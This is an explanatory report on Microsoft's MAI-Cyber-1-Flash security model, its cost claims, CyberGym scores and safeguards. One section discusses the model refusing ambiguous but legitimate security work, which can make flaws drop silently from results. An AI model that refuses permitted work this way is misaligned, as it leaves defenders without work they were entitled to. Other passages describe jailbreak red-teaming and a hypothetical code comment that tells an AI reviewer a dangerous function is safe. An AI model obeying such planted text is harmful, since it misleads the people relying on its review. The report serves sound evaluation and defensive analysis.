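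Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that the MDASH team had worked with Microsoft AI to design the reinforcement learning environment and had supplied the results of past scans of internal projects. These results are valuable because they come from the kinds of code and requests that the model would handle in use. But they would not include flaws that MDASH had missed, so training on them could let the model do what MDASH already did at lower cost without widening the range of flaws it could find.

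Suleyman and Gallot made a much larger claim about data, calling it Microsoft's "deepest advantage" and citing trillions of daily signals from customers' devices, accounts and networks. No published evidence shows that these signals shaped the model, though there is good evidence that internal scans did. The data summary does not list the signals. It doesn't name the past scans either, but they may come under its general heading of security task data. The only user data it describes are prompts from GitHub Copilot customers on the free and individual paid plans who had not opted out. Microsoft filtered these prompts and used them as starting points for practice, and did not train the model to reproduce the logged answers.

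MAI-Cyber-1-Flash does not learn while in use, although the same launch post described cybersecurity as "a live reinforcement learning loop". According to Microsoft's data summary, the model is not continuously trained on new data, and improvements will come in later versions.

### Which tasks go to GPT-5.4

Neither the launch post nor the card explains how MDASH identifies the hard tasks it sends to GPT-5.4. It could send whole stages of the pipeline to the larger model, or run the small model first and send on only the tasks it fails.

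An earlier version of MDASH failed to solve 52 benchmark cases, and Microsoft's June post traced 34 of those failures to the prove stage. Many of the 34 required an input with a complex structure, such as a font, a PDF or a video file, that had to pass the program's format checks and still reach the flaw. The card does not list proving among the parts of MDASH's work that the new model can cover, even though the model's training included it. GPT-5.4 seems likely to do much of the proof writing.

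Microsoft has given three figures for the small model's share of the work.

| Source | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, model card | 80% | Existing models in MDASH that the new model replaced |
| Suleyman and Gallot | Up to 90% | Tasks that Microsoft designed it to handle |
| Weston, in Axios | About 95% | MDASH's "work", with no definition |

All three figures could be true, since they measure different things. The 80% more likely refers to the places in the pipeline where an agent calls a model than to separate models, because Microsoft named only three models in the old combination and 80% of three is not a whole number. "Up to 90%" is a maximum, so the usual share may be lower. Weston may have been counting requests or tokens. The claimed saving depends on the share of cost, which none of the three figures measures.

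The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* emphasised in its headline that Microsoft still depended on OpenAI for the toughest tasks. That is fair, even if those tasks are only a tenth of the total, because they probably include much of the proving.

### What the 50% saving compares

The launch post opened with a promise of "world-class performance at 50% of the cost of leading models". Further down, Suleyman and Gallot made a narrower comparison, saying that the new combination of models costs half as much as MDASH's previous best one. That one used GPT-5.4, the coding model GPT-5.3-codex, and the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, all from OpenAI.

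Microsoft used a different comparison for performance than for cost. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model* names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the models that Microsoft claimed to beat. Microsoft published no comparison of what MDASH and Mythos cost to run, though a reader could easily conclude from the post's headline that MDASH costs half as much. Microsoft clarified the post's benchmark claims on 13 August but did not change the headline about cost. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, repeats the wording about leading models.

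Microsoft also did not say whether the 50% lower cost was per scan, per benchmark run or per proven flaw, or whether customers would pay less.

A simple sum shows what a saving of 50% against the old combination would require. Set the old cost at 1. Let *f* be the share of that cost that moves to the small model, and *r* the small model's price for the same work relative to the old price. Then:

cost = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *r*

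The first part is the cost of the work that stays with GPT-5.4, and the second is the cost of the work that moves to the small model. If *f* is 0.9, the total is 0.5 when *r* is about 0.44, so the small model has to do its share for about 44% of what that work used to cost. But 90% of the tasks may not account for 90% of the cost, because hard tasks take longer reasoning and more attempts. If the tasks that move made up only 60% of the old cost, *r* would have to be about 0.17 to reach the same total.

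Suppose that the small model takes 90% of the tasks and that each remaining task used to cost *k* times as much as an easy one. The share *f* is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*k*), which gives these illustrative results:

| Cost of a hard task relative to an easy one (*k*) | Share of old cost that moves (*f*) | Relative price needed for a 50% saving (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
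| 6 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, the hard tasks account for half of the old bill, so even a free small model would cut it by only half. Microsoft has not published *f*, *r* or *k*.

The relative price depends on both the number of tokens the model uses and the price per token. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) advertised that the parent model used up to 60% fewer tokens than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. That figure comes from one software repair test, and the reduction was between 6% and 14% on the other three coding tests in the parent model's card. Failed attempts also add to the price. If GPT-5.4 had to repeat a tenth of the work that had moved to the smaller model, the required *r* in the first row would fall from 0.44 to 0.34.

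Even so, a relative price of 0.17 is plausible for a model with 5 billion active parameters. The 50% saving is believable compared with MDASH's own previous models, but Microsoft has given no evidence that it holds against anyone else's.

### The model's scores without MDASH

Microsoft also tested the model in what the card calls a lightweight terminal harness, which lets a model type commands and read the results but provides none of MDASH's specialist agents or debates. The system's 95.95% score on CyberGym is a separate result, obtained with GPT-5.4 and the full harness.

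| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVEBench | Exploiting real vulnerabilities in web applications | 0.314 |
| CyberSecEval4, threat intelligence | Understanding information about attackers | 0.553 |
| CyberSecEval4, malware analysis | Understanding malicious software | 0.33 |
| CRSBench | The whole process of automated flaw-finding and repair | 0.651 |
| ExploitGym | Writing exploits for operating-system kernels, ordinary programs and browsers | 0 in all three categories |

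Microsoft does not report other models' scores under the same conditions or how many attempts the model had at each task, so it's hard to tell whether 0.314 is good for a model of this size. The model scored highest on CRSBench, the test closest to MDASH's job, as one would expect from its training. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so the gaps between the scores don't mean much.

The zeros on ExploitGym could mean that the model cannot write such exploits. The model may also have refused the tasks, because Microsoft tested the released version, which it had trained to decline offensive work such as writing exploits. The simple harness is a third possible cause, since writing an exploit takes many steps and a model with few tools may run out of time.

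The CVEBench score is weak evidence against a blanket refusal, because that benchmark also involves attacks and the model succeeded at some of them. The model may accept web attacks that look like routine security testing but refuse to attack a browser or a kernel, or it may attempt both and fail at browser and kernel attacks because they are too hard. Microsoft could distinguish these explanations by testing a version without the safety training or by counting the ExploitGym transcripts that contain a refusal. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals in the ExploitGym run that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

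The difference affects the risk of misuse. If the model lacks the ability, a criminal who gets past its refusals gains little, but if it has the ability and declines to use it, safety depends on those refusals. Given these zeros, Microsoft would also need another model to write the exploits with which Kim hopes to test patches.

### Safeguards and access

Microsoft restricted both what the model will do and who can use it. It trained the model to carry out defensive tasks, such as fixing bugs, and to decline offensive ones, such as deploying malware. It also trained the model to forget material that could help with harmful tasks unrelated to cyber defense, including weapons development, violence and child endangerment. The model card contrasts MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with less restricted security models from other developers. It does not include a test of how much of the harmful material the model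 retains.

Only selected MDASH customers can use the model, and Microsoft reviews each one before granting access. They reach it through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for AI models, and may use it only for defensive work within MDASH. The model card lists it as a private preview. Axios reported that a public preview would begin the following week, but it may have confused the model with Project Perception, whose public preview was due then.

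MDASH adds controls around the model. Suleyman and Gallot list separation between customers, encryption, auditable records, role-based permissions, and sealed environments for running code without internet access. The sealed environments are useful against mistakes as well as misuse, because MDASH runs inputs meant to make programs fail.

#### How the AI Red Team tested it

The Microsoft AI Red Team began its assessment with benchmarks of dangerous abilities: writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing exploits from start to finish and carrying out long, multi-step tasks. The team ran them on a network cut off from the internet and from Microsoft's working systems. The card describes these tests but omits their results, which might have settled the question about ExploitGym.

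An automated system then looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts or conversations that get a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The system used PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for this kind of testing, and adapted its attacks as it went. It drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, each with several exchanges, though the card does not make clear whether all of them were attempts against this model. Microsoft did not report how often the attacks succeeded, so the number of conversations doesn't show how well the model resists jailbreaks.

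Microsoft's security specialists also tested the model by hand. They tried to draw out its full abilities, had it work alongside people on realistic security tasks, and checked whether someone could combine several harmless-looking answers into an attack. This last test is important because the model already works by dividing large jobs into small ones.

An independent assessor examined the model and found no critical problems. Microsoft did not name the assessor or describe the scope of the work, and the result doesn't rule out problems of high or medium severity. The assessment is better than no outside check, but readers can't judge its value without knowing who did it and what they tried.

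The card's account focuses on users who want to misuse the model and does not mention testing against instructions hidden in the code being reviewed. A malicious contributor to an open-source project could write a comment telling any AI reviewer that a dangerous function is safe. MDASH's debate stage might catch this, since another agent can challenge the conclusion, but all the agents may read the same comment.

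#### The cost of refusing legitimate work

Microsoft deliberately made the first version cautious. Its safeguards may intervene when a request is ambiguous, lacks context or resembles something harmful, even if the user's purpose is legitimate. Many legitimate requests in security work fit that description. For example, someone who asks for a file that crashes a PDF viewer may want to demonstrate the flaw to the viewer's developer or use the same file to prepare an attack.

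MDASH generates such requests constantly, in its debates and when it writes proofs. A person who is refused can explain their purpose and ask again, but an automated pipeline may treat the refusal as a failed attempt, and the flaw could drop out of the results without anyone noticing. That is worse than a visible error because the customer would believe MDASH had checked the code.

The harness could instead send refused tasks to GPT-5.4, but this would cost more. In the earlier example with *f* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.44, suppose that the small model refuses a tenth of its share and GPT-5.4 does that work at the old cost. The total rises from 50% to 55% of the old bill, even if the refusals cost nothing. GPT-5.4 also has its own safeguards and might refuse some of the same requests.

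Microsoft did not publish a refusal rate for legitimate tasks, so outsiders can't tell how large this problem is. The case for caution is weaker here than for a public chatbot, because every customer has been reviewed. But a criminal could steal a customer's account, and an employee could misuse one. Microsoft also had no experience with how customers would use its first security model, and it said it might adjust the balance as it learned more. In the meantime, excessive caution hinders defenders rather than attackers, who can use models that don't refuse.

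### The successors, to December 2026

Microsoft announced a replacement, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, on 17 November 2026, less than four months after the original. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claimed that the new model delivered better quality than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark of finding real vulnerabilities, at less than 2% of the cost per task.

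The software directory TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) reports that the new model solved 92.3% of the tasks and the larger rival 91.5%, with the rival limited to half the reasoning budget. That is a lead of six or seven tasks out of 813, which could be due to chance. The cost claim is more impressive, since Microsoft lists the model at $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million of output, a hundredth of the larger model's prices. The comparison uses the cost of running the evaluation, which may differ from what a customer pays.

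If MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was similarly cheap, the July saving of only 50% would mean that the remaining GPT-5.4 usage cost about half as much as the old bill. That would fit the lower rows of the table above, where a few hard tasks account for most of the cost.

MAI Cyber 2 Flash can take in a million tokens at once, which TrustList describes as four times the limit of MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash, evidently an intermediate version. Microsoft planned to keep the new model exclusive to its own security products and to have it automatically replace the existing model in MDASH for eligible customers from mid-December 2026. Microsoft left 92 of the benchmark's 905 tasks out of its results because they overlapped with the new model's training data. It reported removing benchmark material from the public datasets used to train MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, but did not name the benchmarks.

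## What the CyberGym scores show, May to August 2026

Microsoft's main public evidence that MDASH beats its rivals is a set of scores on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The company announced 88.45% in May 2026, 96.55% in June and 95.95% in July, by which time MAI-Cyber-1-Flash had replaced most of the older models. In July, Microsoft also said that MDASH was 12 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos. On 13 August it removed that figure and explained that the July score included crashes caused by flaws other than the ones being tested.

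### How CyberGym works

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the *CyberGym* benchmark at the University of California, Berkeley. They started with flaws that Google's fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had found in 188 open-source projects and that developers had since fixed. The flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025. For each one, the researchers saved the code from just before and just after the patch, and had a language model rewrite the developer's note about the patch as a description of the flaw, typically 24 words long.

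Microsoft ran MDASH at level 1, the benchmark's standard setting. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched source code, which typically has about 387,000 lines in more than 1,100 files. It must write a proof of concept for that flaw, and it can try inputs on a working copy of the program. At level 0, the agent gets no description and has to find a flaw itself. At levels 2 and 3, it gets extra help, up to and including the patch.

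GPT-4.1, one of the early models that Wang and colleagues tested, reproduced about 9% of the flaws with the description (level 1) and 3.5% without it (level 0). Suleyman and Gallot called CyberGym the "gold standard" for measuring how well systems find vulnerabilities. But a level 1 score is the share of flaws that a system can prove after being told what they are, so a score of 96% does not mean that MDASH would find 96% of the unknown flaws in a company's code.

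CyberGym's tasks cover only memory-safety errors, nearly all in C and C++ code, because existing tools detect such errors reliably. They leave out logic flaws, such as a way to bypass a security check. CyberGym also doesn't test patches or count false alarms.

CyberGym's tasks were hard when the benchmark appeared. Wang and colleagues cited research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. The best result in their own tests was 22%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. The AI security company depthfirst wrote in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that Claude Mythos Preview "shocked the industry" in April 2026 by scoring 83.1%.

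### One task from start to finish

One of the tasks that Wang and colleagues describe involves MNG, a format for animated images. The task description included the name of the faulty function, ReadMNGImage, and the condition that triggers the flaw, which is that a part of the file called the LOOP chunk is shorter than five bytes. The function evidently reads five bytes without checking that they are there, so it reads memory past the end of a shorter chunk.

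The agent, running on GPT-4.1, searched the source code for the function, worked out the structure of a LOOP chunk and found a sample MNG file among the project's tests. It tried to inspect the file byte by byte, but the tool it needed was missing, so it installed it. It then built a file with a valid signature and a LOOP chunk that was too short. The program did not crash. The agent added a zero byte and tried again, and this time AddressSanitizer stopped the program and reported a read past the end of a block of memory.

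To check the result, the benchmark's software runs the file on the unpatched program and then on the patched one. If only the unpatched version crashes, the file must depend on the flaw that the patch removed. If the file instead crashed the program through an unrelated mistake, for example in the code that handles the image's width, the patch to the LOOP code would make no difference. Both versions would crash, and the agent would fail the task.

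### Target, any-crash and final-submission scores

The test with both versions gives the target score. An any-crash score also credits inputs that crash the old version through some other flaw.

These off-target crashes are real errors, and they can help people looking for unknown flaws. Wang and colleagues counted 759 of them among the inputs their agents produced. Of those inputs, 35 also crashed the newest version of the program and led the researchers to at least nine previously unreported flaws. But an off-target crash doesn't show that the system can reproduce a particular flaw, which is what CyberGym tests. The UK AI Security Institute's own version of the benchmark, *CyberGym*, therefore lists reproduced flaws and new ones in separate columns.

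The number of inputs a system may submit also affects the score. Under Microsoft's "any-of" rule, a system can submit several inputs for a task and passes if any of them triggers the target flaw. Under the final-submission rule, introduced in July, the system must choose one. This is closer to ordinary use, since a developer who receives a report about an unpatched flaw has no patched version to help sort good inputs from bad ones.

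NSFOCUS, a security company that reported a score of 95.02%, said its agent submits a single final proof of concept for each task. According to its technical report, the agent may submit an input only after it passes five checks. For instance, the crash must involve the right file, and a debugger must confirm the expected cause.

In August Microsoft gave all three scores for MDASH. They imply that in about 84 tasks MDASH crashed the program only through flaws other than the target. If the scores come from the same run, then in about 62 more tasks MDASH produced a correct input but did not choose it, or Microsoft discarded the result. Microsoft said it had filtered out borderline cases that the benchmark's software might wrongly accept as valid crashes.

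### Whether the new model raised the score

| Announced in 2026 | System | Score | Tasks solved | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | MDASH, original pipeline | 88.45% | 1,333 | Not stated |
| 2 June | MDASH, rebuilt pipeline with the same models | 96.55% | 1,455 | Any-crash |
| 27 July | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% | 1,446 | Any-crash |
| 13 August | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 90.4% | about 1,362 | Target, any-of |
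| 13 August | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | about 1,300 | Target, final-submission |

According to the model card, replacing 80% of the existing models in MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash "improved" the CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%. That comparison omits MDASH's June score of 96.55%. Between May and June, Microsoft rebuilt the pipeline but kept the same models, so that any gain would come from the rebuild. The version with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash solved nine fewer tasks than the June version.

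A difference of nine tasks out of 1,507 could easily be due to chance, and Microsoft did not report how much the score varies when the same system runs twice. The figures are therefore consistent with a cheaper model that roughly maintained the score, which is still a good result if it halved the cost of running MDASH. Microsoft's product page is closer to this reading, since it advertises "comparable performance" at half the cost and does not mention an improvement.

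A fair test of the new model would run the June pipeline twice, once with the old models and once with the new one, and count successes the same way both times. The published runs come close to this, but Microsoft may have changed the pipeline again between June and July. If it did, the new model could be somewhat better or worse than the nine-task difference suggests.

### Which rule the May figure used

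Microsoft did not say in May how it had counted successes, which affects how much improvement the scores show for MDASH. The best evidence is the leaderboard on which the company claimed first place. Wang and colleagues wrote there in May that they ranked systems by the percentage of target vulnerabilities reproduced, and that they counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The 88.45% was therefore probably the percentage of target vulnerabilities that MDASH reproduced.

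The scores are open to some doubt because companies reported their own and no independent party had verified them, as GeekWire pointed out at the time. Microsoft described MDASH as submitting inputs and retrieving "flags", the tokens that mark a success, but did not say whether the patched version of the program was used. Microsoft (2026) announced at its Build conference on 2 June that MDASH had "jumped roughly 10%" to 96.55%, but did not name a scoring rule. The increase is meaningful only if both scores follow the same rule.

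If May's figure was a target score, the comparable figure is the 90.4% that Microsoft gave in August, which means the rebuild and the new model together added about 29 tasks, or two percentage points. If May's figure was an any-crash score, the rebuild alone added 122 tasks, a large improvement. Either way, the figures don't show that the new model caused the rise to 95.95%.

Some of the gain from the rebuild may also be specific to CyberGym, because Microsoft used its results on the benchmark to guide the work. In May it had found that 82% of the findings aimed at the wrong part of the code came from tasks whose vague descriptions named no file or function. In other tasks the agent had written its input in the format of the wrong fuzzer. By June MDASH was better at recognising the small test programs through which fuzzers feed data into a project. In any codebase that has these programs,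 recognising them helps in judging whether an attacker can reach a flaw, but it is especially helpful on a benchmark that consists entirely of flaws found by fuzzing.

### The 52 tasks that MDASH missed in June

Microsoft attributed 34 of the misses to the prove stage and 10 to validation. In the other 8, the scan stage did not find the intended flaw.

The scanning failures were partly due to the task descriptions. The only detail in one was that a buffer overflowed "when a tag is found", which is little help in a large codebase. In another task, MDASH prioritized ordinary C code, but the flaw was in a parser. Some proving failures had little to do with understanding the flaw. A program might take too long to build, or an input might crash MDASH's copy of the program but not the benchmark's.

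Microsoft then gave the 52 tasks to newer models. It added GPT-5.5 to the models that search for flaws and tried three models for writing the proofs. MDASH solved 19 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the proofs, 21 with GPT-5.5 and 23 with GPT-5.5-Cyber. These are all any-crash results.

Much of the benefit came from more precise findings. In one task, the older models warned of a "risk if any destructor or cleanup code attempts to free" some memory, and the validation stage rejected the warning as unproven. GPT-5.5 named the line that called the clean-up routine and the two pointers it freed, which gave the other agents something definite to check.

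In another task, which involved an audio format, only GPT-5.5-Cyber produced a working proof. The agent modified the program to reveal an internal value, then kept altering the input until that value exceeded 128. This let it find a malicious audio file by trial and error. Writing one from first principles would have required a thorough understanding of how the program decodes sound.

Microsoft projected scores of 97.8%, 97.9% and 98.1% from these trials, assuming that the new combinations would still solve everything the old one had. That assumption is generous because agents' results vary. A second run of the old models would probably have solved some of the 52 and failed some tasks that they had solved before. If a new combination failed just 2% of the 1,455 tasks already solved, it would lose 29, more than the best trial gained. Only a run on all 1,507 tasks could confirm the projections.

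The small differences between the three provers are even less informative, as Microsoft acknowledged. OpenAI had said that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more willing than GPT-5.5 to do security work, but not much more capable. Two extra tasks out of 52 could be due to that willingness or to chance.

### The July comparison with other models

Suleyman and Gallot's announcement charted five CyberGym scores. MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 scored 95.95%, followed by GPT-5.5 Cyber at 85.6%, Mythos 5 at 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber at 83.2%. Suleyman and Gallot described the MDASH result as "+12 pt above Mythos".

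The scoring rules almost certainly did not match. The MDASH figure counted any crash, whereas the leaderboard had ranked its entries by target flaws. The lead shrinks a good deal when Microsoft's other two scores take the place of the any-crash one:

| Rule applied to MDASH | MDASH score | Lead over GPT-5.5 Cyber | Lead over Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-crash | 95.95% | 10.4 points | 12.2 points |
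| Target, any-of | 90.4% | 4.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Target, final-submission | 86.3% | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |

The middle row is probably the fairest comparison, but the number of attempts may differ. Tech Jack Solutions notes in its guide to the leaderboard that the score for the earlier Mythos Preview came from one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. Microsoft did not say how many attempts MDASH had. Mythos 5 failed about 244 tasks. If it had a second attempt at each, with an invented one-in-four chance of success, it would solve about 61 more and reach nearly 88%. An extra attempt could therefore raise the score as much as several months of progress in the models. The last row may favor or disadvantage the rivals, depending on how many inputs their developers allowed them to submit.

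The harnesses were certainly different, since the other four entries are single models working through a simpler agent framework. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said at Build that MDASH found exploitable bugs "better than any single model does". Security Point Break (2026) called Nadella's comparison "only slightly off". The comparison is fair as a description of what a customer can buy, but it is little evidence of whose models are better, particularly since one of the two models in the winning system was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In June, OpenAI had made a narrower claim, reported by The Decoder, that GPT-5.5-Cyber was the most capable *single* model for finding and patching flaws.

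Independent researchers have not settled the matter. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical report on training security models, tested open models on all 1,507 tasks in the same harness but had to use the developers' own figures for the closed models.

### The change to the announcement

The two versions of Suleyman and Gallot's announcement are nearly identical. The 27 July version reports a 96% score and a 12-point lead over Mythos. The 13 August version specifies that 96% is the any-crash score and replaces the 12-point lead with the statement that the system "outperforms Mythos on the CyberGym leaderboard". A note at the end of this version defines the three scoring rules and adds the scores of 90.4% and 86.3%.

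Microsoft called the note a clarification and did not explain why it had dropped the 12-point margin. The obvious reason is that the margin came from comparing an any-crash score with target scores. The replacement claim is more modest and fits the published numbers, since 86.3% is higher than 83.8%.

The amended page still has the chart, with 95.95% beside the four lower scores, and still describes MDASH as "beating Mythos, Gemini and GPT". A reader who looks only at the chart would get the same impression as in July. The note does not mention that an earlier version gave a margin.

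By then the original claim had spread. Quartz (2026) had reported the 12 percentage points the day after the event, and SecurityWeek's summary credited the new model alone with outscoring its rivals. But Axios had made clear that the model achieved the score in combination with GPT-5.4.

### How much the harness contributes

Microsoft had an answer to the objection that it was comparing a system with models. "The model is one input. The system is the product," it wrote in May. On this view, customers need a tool that proves flaws, and it doesn't matter to them whether its success comes from the model or the software around it.

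Other entrants' results support the idea that the harness matters. The clearest case is Whitzard, a system from Fudan University in Shanghai, which solved 1,374 tasks, or 91.2%, with one inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. 江 (2026) reported in *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper, that this was 14.5% above DeepSeek's own published result with the model. The harness therefore added about 15 percentage points if the 14.5% means points, or about 12 if it means a relative increase, assuming that DeepSeek and the university counted in the same way.

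The result is also awkward for Microsoft because Whitzard reached about the same score as MDASH without a panel of different models, and a full run cost less than 5,000 yuan (roughly $700). A good harness with a single cheap model can therefore do well on CyberGym. Wang and colleagues had found some support for variety in their early tests, where four different agent frameworks using the same model together solved nearly twice as many tasks as the best one did alone. But part of that gain came from having four attempts.

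*Ranked First on CyberGym*, by the security company TrendAI, takes the argument for the harness furthest. It reports a score of 97% for AESIR, TrendAI's seven-model system. Ordinary fuzzing and altered versions of earlier proofs produced about 30% of AESIR's proofs without a language model. This is a useful finding about cost, and it agrees with what Team Atlanta's contest had shown about conventional tools.

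The same post shows how a system can become fitted to a benchmark. TrendAI developed AESIR over 60 rounds, stored what worked, and reused successful inputs on related tasks. It said that AESIR had no access to the patch or the patched program while solving a task. Even so, a system developed over 60 rounds on a fixed set of flaws should do better on them than on a new customer's code. Microsoft was more careful on one point, choosing not to use OSS-Fuzz's collections of test inputs for the benchmark because they might contain the known proofs.

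### The leaderboard after July

MDASH led the leaderboard in May, with Mythos Preview second at 83.1% and GPT-5.5 third at 81.8%. It had lost the lead by 8 August, when, according to TrendAI (2026), the previous leader posted 93.2%. That was the Chinese company Sangfor. In mid-August Whitzard was second, MDASH third and a system from Google's Wiz fourth. TrendAI took first place by 28 August and listed the leading systems as follows:

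| Rank | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AESIR (TrendAI) | 97.0% |
| 2 | Sangfor AI | 93.2% |
| 3 | Whitzard (Fudan University) | 91.2% |
| 4 | MDASH (Microsoft) | 91.0% |
| 5 | Wiz Atlas | 90.9% |
| 6 | DoGNAVY (DARKNAVY) | 90.8% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% |
| 12 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |

The 91.0% for MDASH is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's note of 13 August, which gave MDASH's leaderboard score as 86.3%. Microsoft may have submitted a better run at about that time. At 86.3%, MDASH would have ranked below Wiz and DARKNAVY. GPT-5.6 Sol also scores slightly higher here than in Microsoft's July chart, so the single models' results were changing too.

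MDASH looked much less impressive against other complete systems than it did in the July chart. It led Wiz Atlas by one or two tasks and DARKNAVY by about three, which is too little to show which product is better.

On 4 September, the Israeli company Dream (2026) announced 96.6% as the highest score ever recorded, a week after TrendAI had announced 97%. NSFOCUS has also claimed first place, with 95.02%. These claims may refer to different dates or scoring rules, but a buyer can't tell whether they do from the percentages alone.

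### A benchmark near its ceiling

The company depthfirst, which sells its own security tools, argues in an essay that level 1 can no longer separate the best systems. Systems fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a description that does not match the patch or a detection tool that reports the crash differently. The company concluded that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

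For the original paper, Wang and colleagues checked 300 tasks by hand and judged that their filter for adequate descriptions had been right 96% of the time. If the same rate holds for the whole benchmark, about 60 tasks have poor descriptions, which is more than the 52 that MDASH missed in June. A system can still solve such a task by searching widely or by luck, and under the any-crash rule it does not have to identify the intended flaw.

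Models may also have seen the flaws in training, because the flaws, patches and discussions are public. Wang and colleagues tested for this by comparing flaws from before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference. But each of the later groups contained only 88 to 142 tasks, too few to rule out a modest effect, and early models solved few of them. The comparison is impossible for a model whose training data runs past April 2025, because no unseen tasks remain.

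Microsoft gave a similar warning in June. It said its score showed an ability to reason about known vulnerabilities, but that real searches involve ambiguity, missing information and changing software "that extend beyond any fixed benchmark". Microsoft also said it wanted to help develop tests of the whole process, from discovery to repair.

Such tests already exist. The Berkeley group released *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) in June, with more than 900 tasks in which an agent must discover a flaw, prove it and patch it. Microsoft used this benchmark in November for its next model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash. The testing company Vals AI used only vulnerabilities that became known after CyberGym's and ran every model in the same simple harness. Its patch test also compares the repaired program with the maintainers' fix on hidden inputs, so a patch that only stops the original crash does not pass.

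## Project Perception as announced in July 2026

When MDASH finds a flaw in a program's source code, Project Perception is supposed to work out which machines run the program, what an intruder could reach from them and what the organisation should change. Techzine's *Microsoft announces Perception for more security context* presented it mainly as a new way to combine Microsoft's existing security tools, and Perception does rely on those tools to observe and alter a network.

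### The six layers

Microsoft called the design a "Cyber Stack" and drew it as six layers, with sensors at the bottom and actuators at the top.

| Layer | What it takes in | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and sensors | Activity on devices, accounts, data, clouds, applications and AI systems | Records of events, such as sign-ins and alerts |
| Context | Those records, threat intelligence and knowledge about the organisation | A connected, continuously updated picture of the organisation |
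| Models | A question from an agent and the relevant part of the picture | An answer or a plan |
| Harness | A security goal and the agents and models available | Tasks for particular agents |
| Agents | Tasks, context and the results of other agents | Findings, judgements and proposed fixes |
| Actuators | A decision to act | A change to a real system |

The sensors are mostly software that customers already run. For example, Microsoft Defender records which programs start on a laptop, and Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts, records who signs in and from where.

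The harness chooses a model for each task based on quality, reliability, speed and cost. An alert about a live attack needs a quick answer, but an agent tracing a complicated route through a network may need a stronger model and can wait longer for a response. Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* recommends switching models this way in any AI security product. Microsoft planned to use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for security tasks outside MDASH at a later date.

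An orchestrator agent assigns the work, and the agents exchange results over a message bus, according to Montenegro's (2026) analysis for the research firm Futurum, *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*. A message bus is a shared channel where a red agent can post a finding and a blue agent can pick it up without a direct connection between them.

MDASH is separate from this harness. Kim told Microsoft's interviewer that MDASH plugs in at an early phase, so it supplies findings to the larger system and doesn't run it. Some accounts, including the United Nations University's *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test*, instead describe MDASH as the basis for all of Perception.

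Microsoft explained the actuators least, and Foley noted that officials gave no specifics about how they would work. In CRN's *Microsoft's Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools*, Aleš Holeček, the chief architect of Microsoft's security business, said that the sensors Microsoft had already installed could also carry out fixes. The same Defender software that reports on a laptop can cut it off from the network, so the bottom and top layers are largely the same products.

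### How logs become a security context

Gallot told the launch audience that an agent working on Microsoft's raw data would be very slow and produce "terrible results", Infosecurity Magazine reported. One reason is the volume of data. Microsoft's 100 trillion daily signals average about 62 million for each of the 1.6 million customers it cites. If each signal took 50 tokens (an invented figure), a model would have to read about 3.1 billion tokens a day for each customer, enough to fill the context length of MAI-Cyber-1-Flash about 12,000 times. Reading them once would cost about $310 at the price Microsoft lists for that model's successor, and about $31,000 at the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

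The agent is also less accurate, because each log covers only part of an event. One product may identify an employee by email address and another by a number, so the agent has to work out that both refer to the same person. Most of what it reads is irrelevant, and Kim had found with MDASH that models miss things when given too much information at once. An agent that starts from raw logs has to repeat this work for every investigation.

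Microsoft connects security data beforehand and stores the result, which it calls the security context. Its diagram shows eight sources, including Defender, Entra ID and the log-collecting service Sentinel, sending streams of events about devices, identities, alerts and exposures into a set of graphs. A graph here is a set of points joined by links, where a point might be a person, a laptop or a server, and a link is a relationship between two of them.

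Suppose one log records that Ana signed in to laptop 12, a second that her account belongs to the group "web support", and a third that this group can administer server 7. Each record is unremarkable alone, but together they show that someone who steals Ana's password can take over server 7. Security specialists call such a chain an attack path, and they call moving from one machine to the next lateral movement. An ordinary search algorithm can follow the links and list every path from Ana's account without a language model. The agent saves tokens because it then reads only a few lines describing the path. Microsoft did not say in July how large that saving was.

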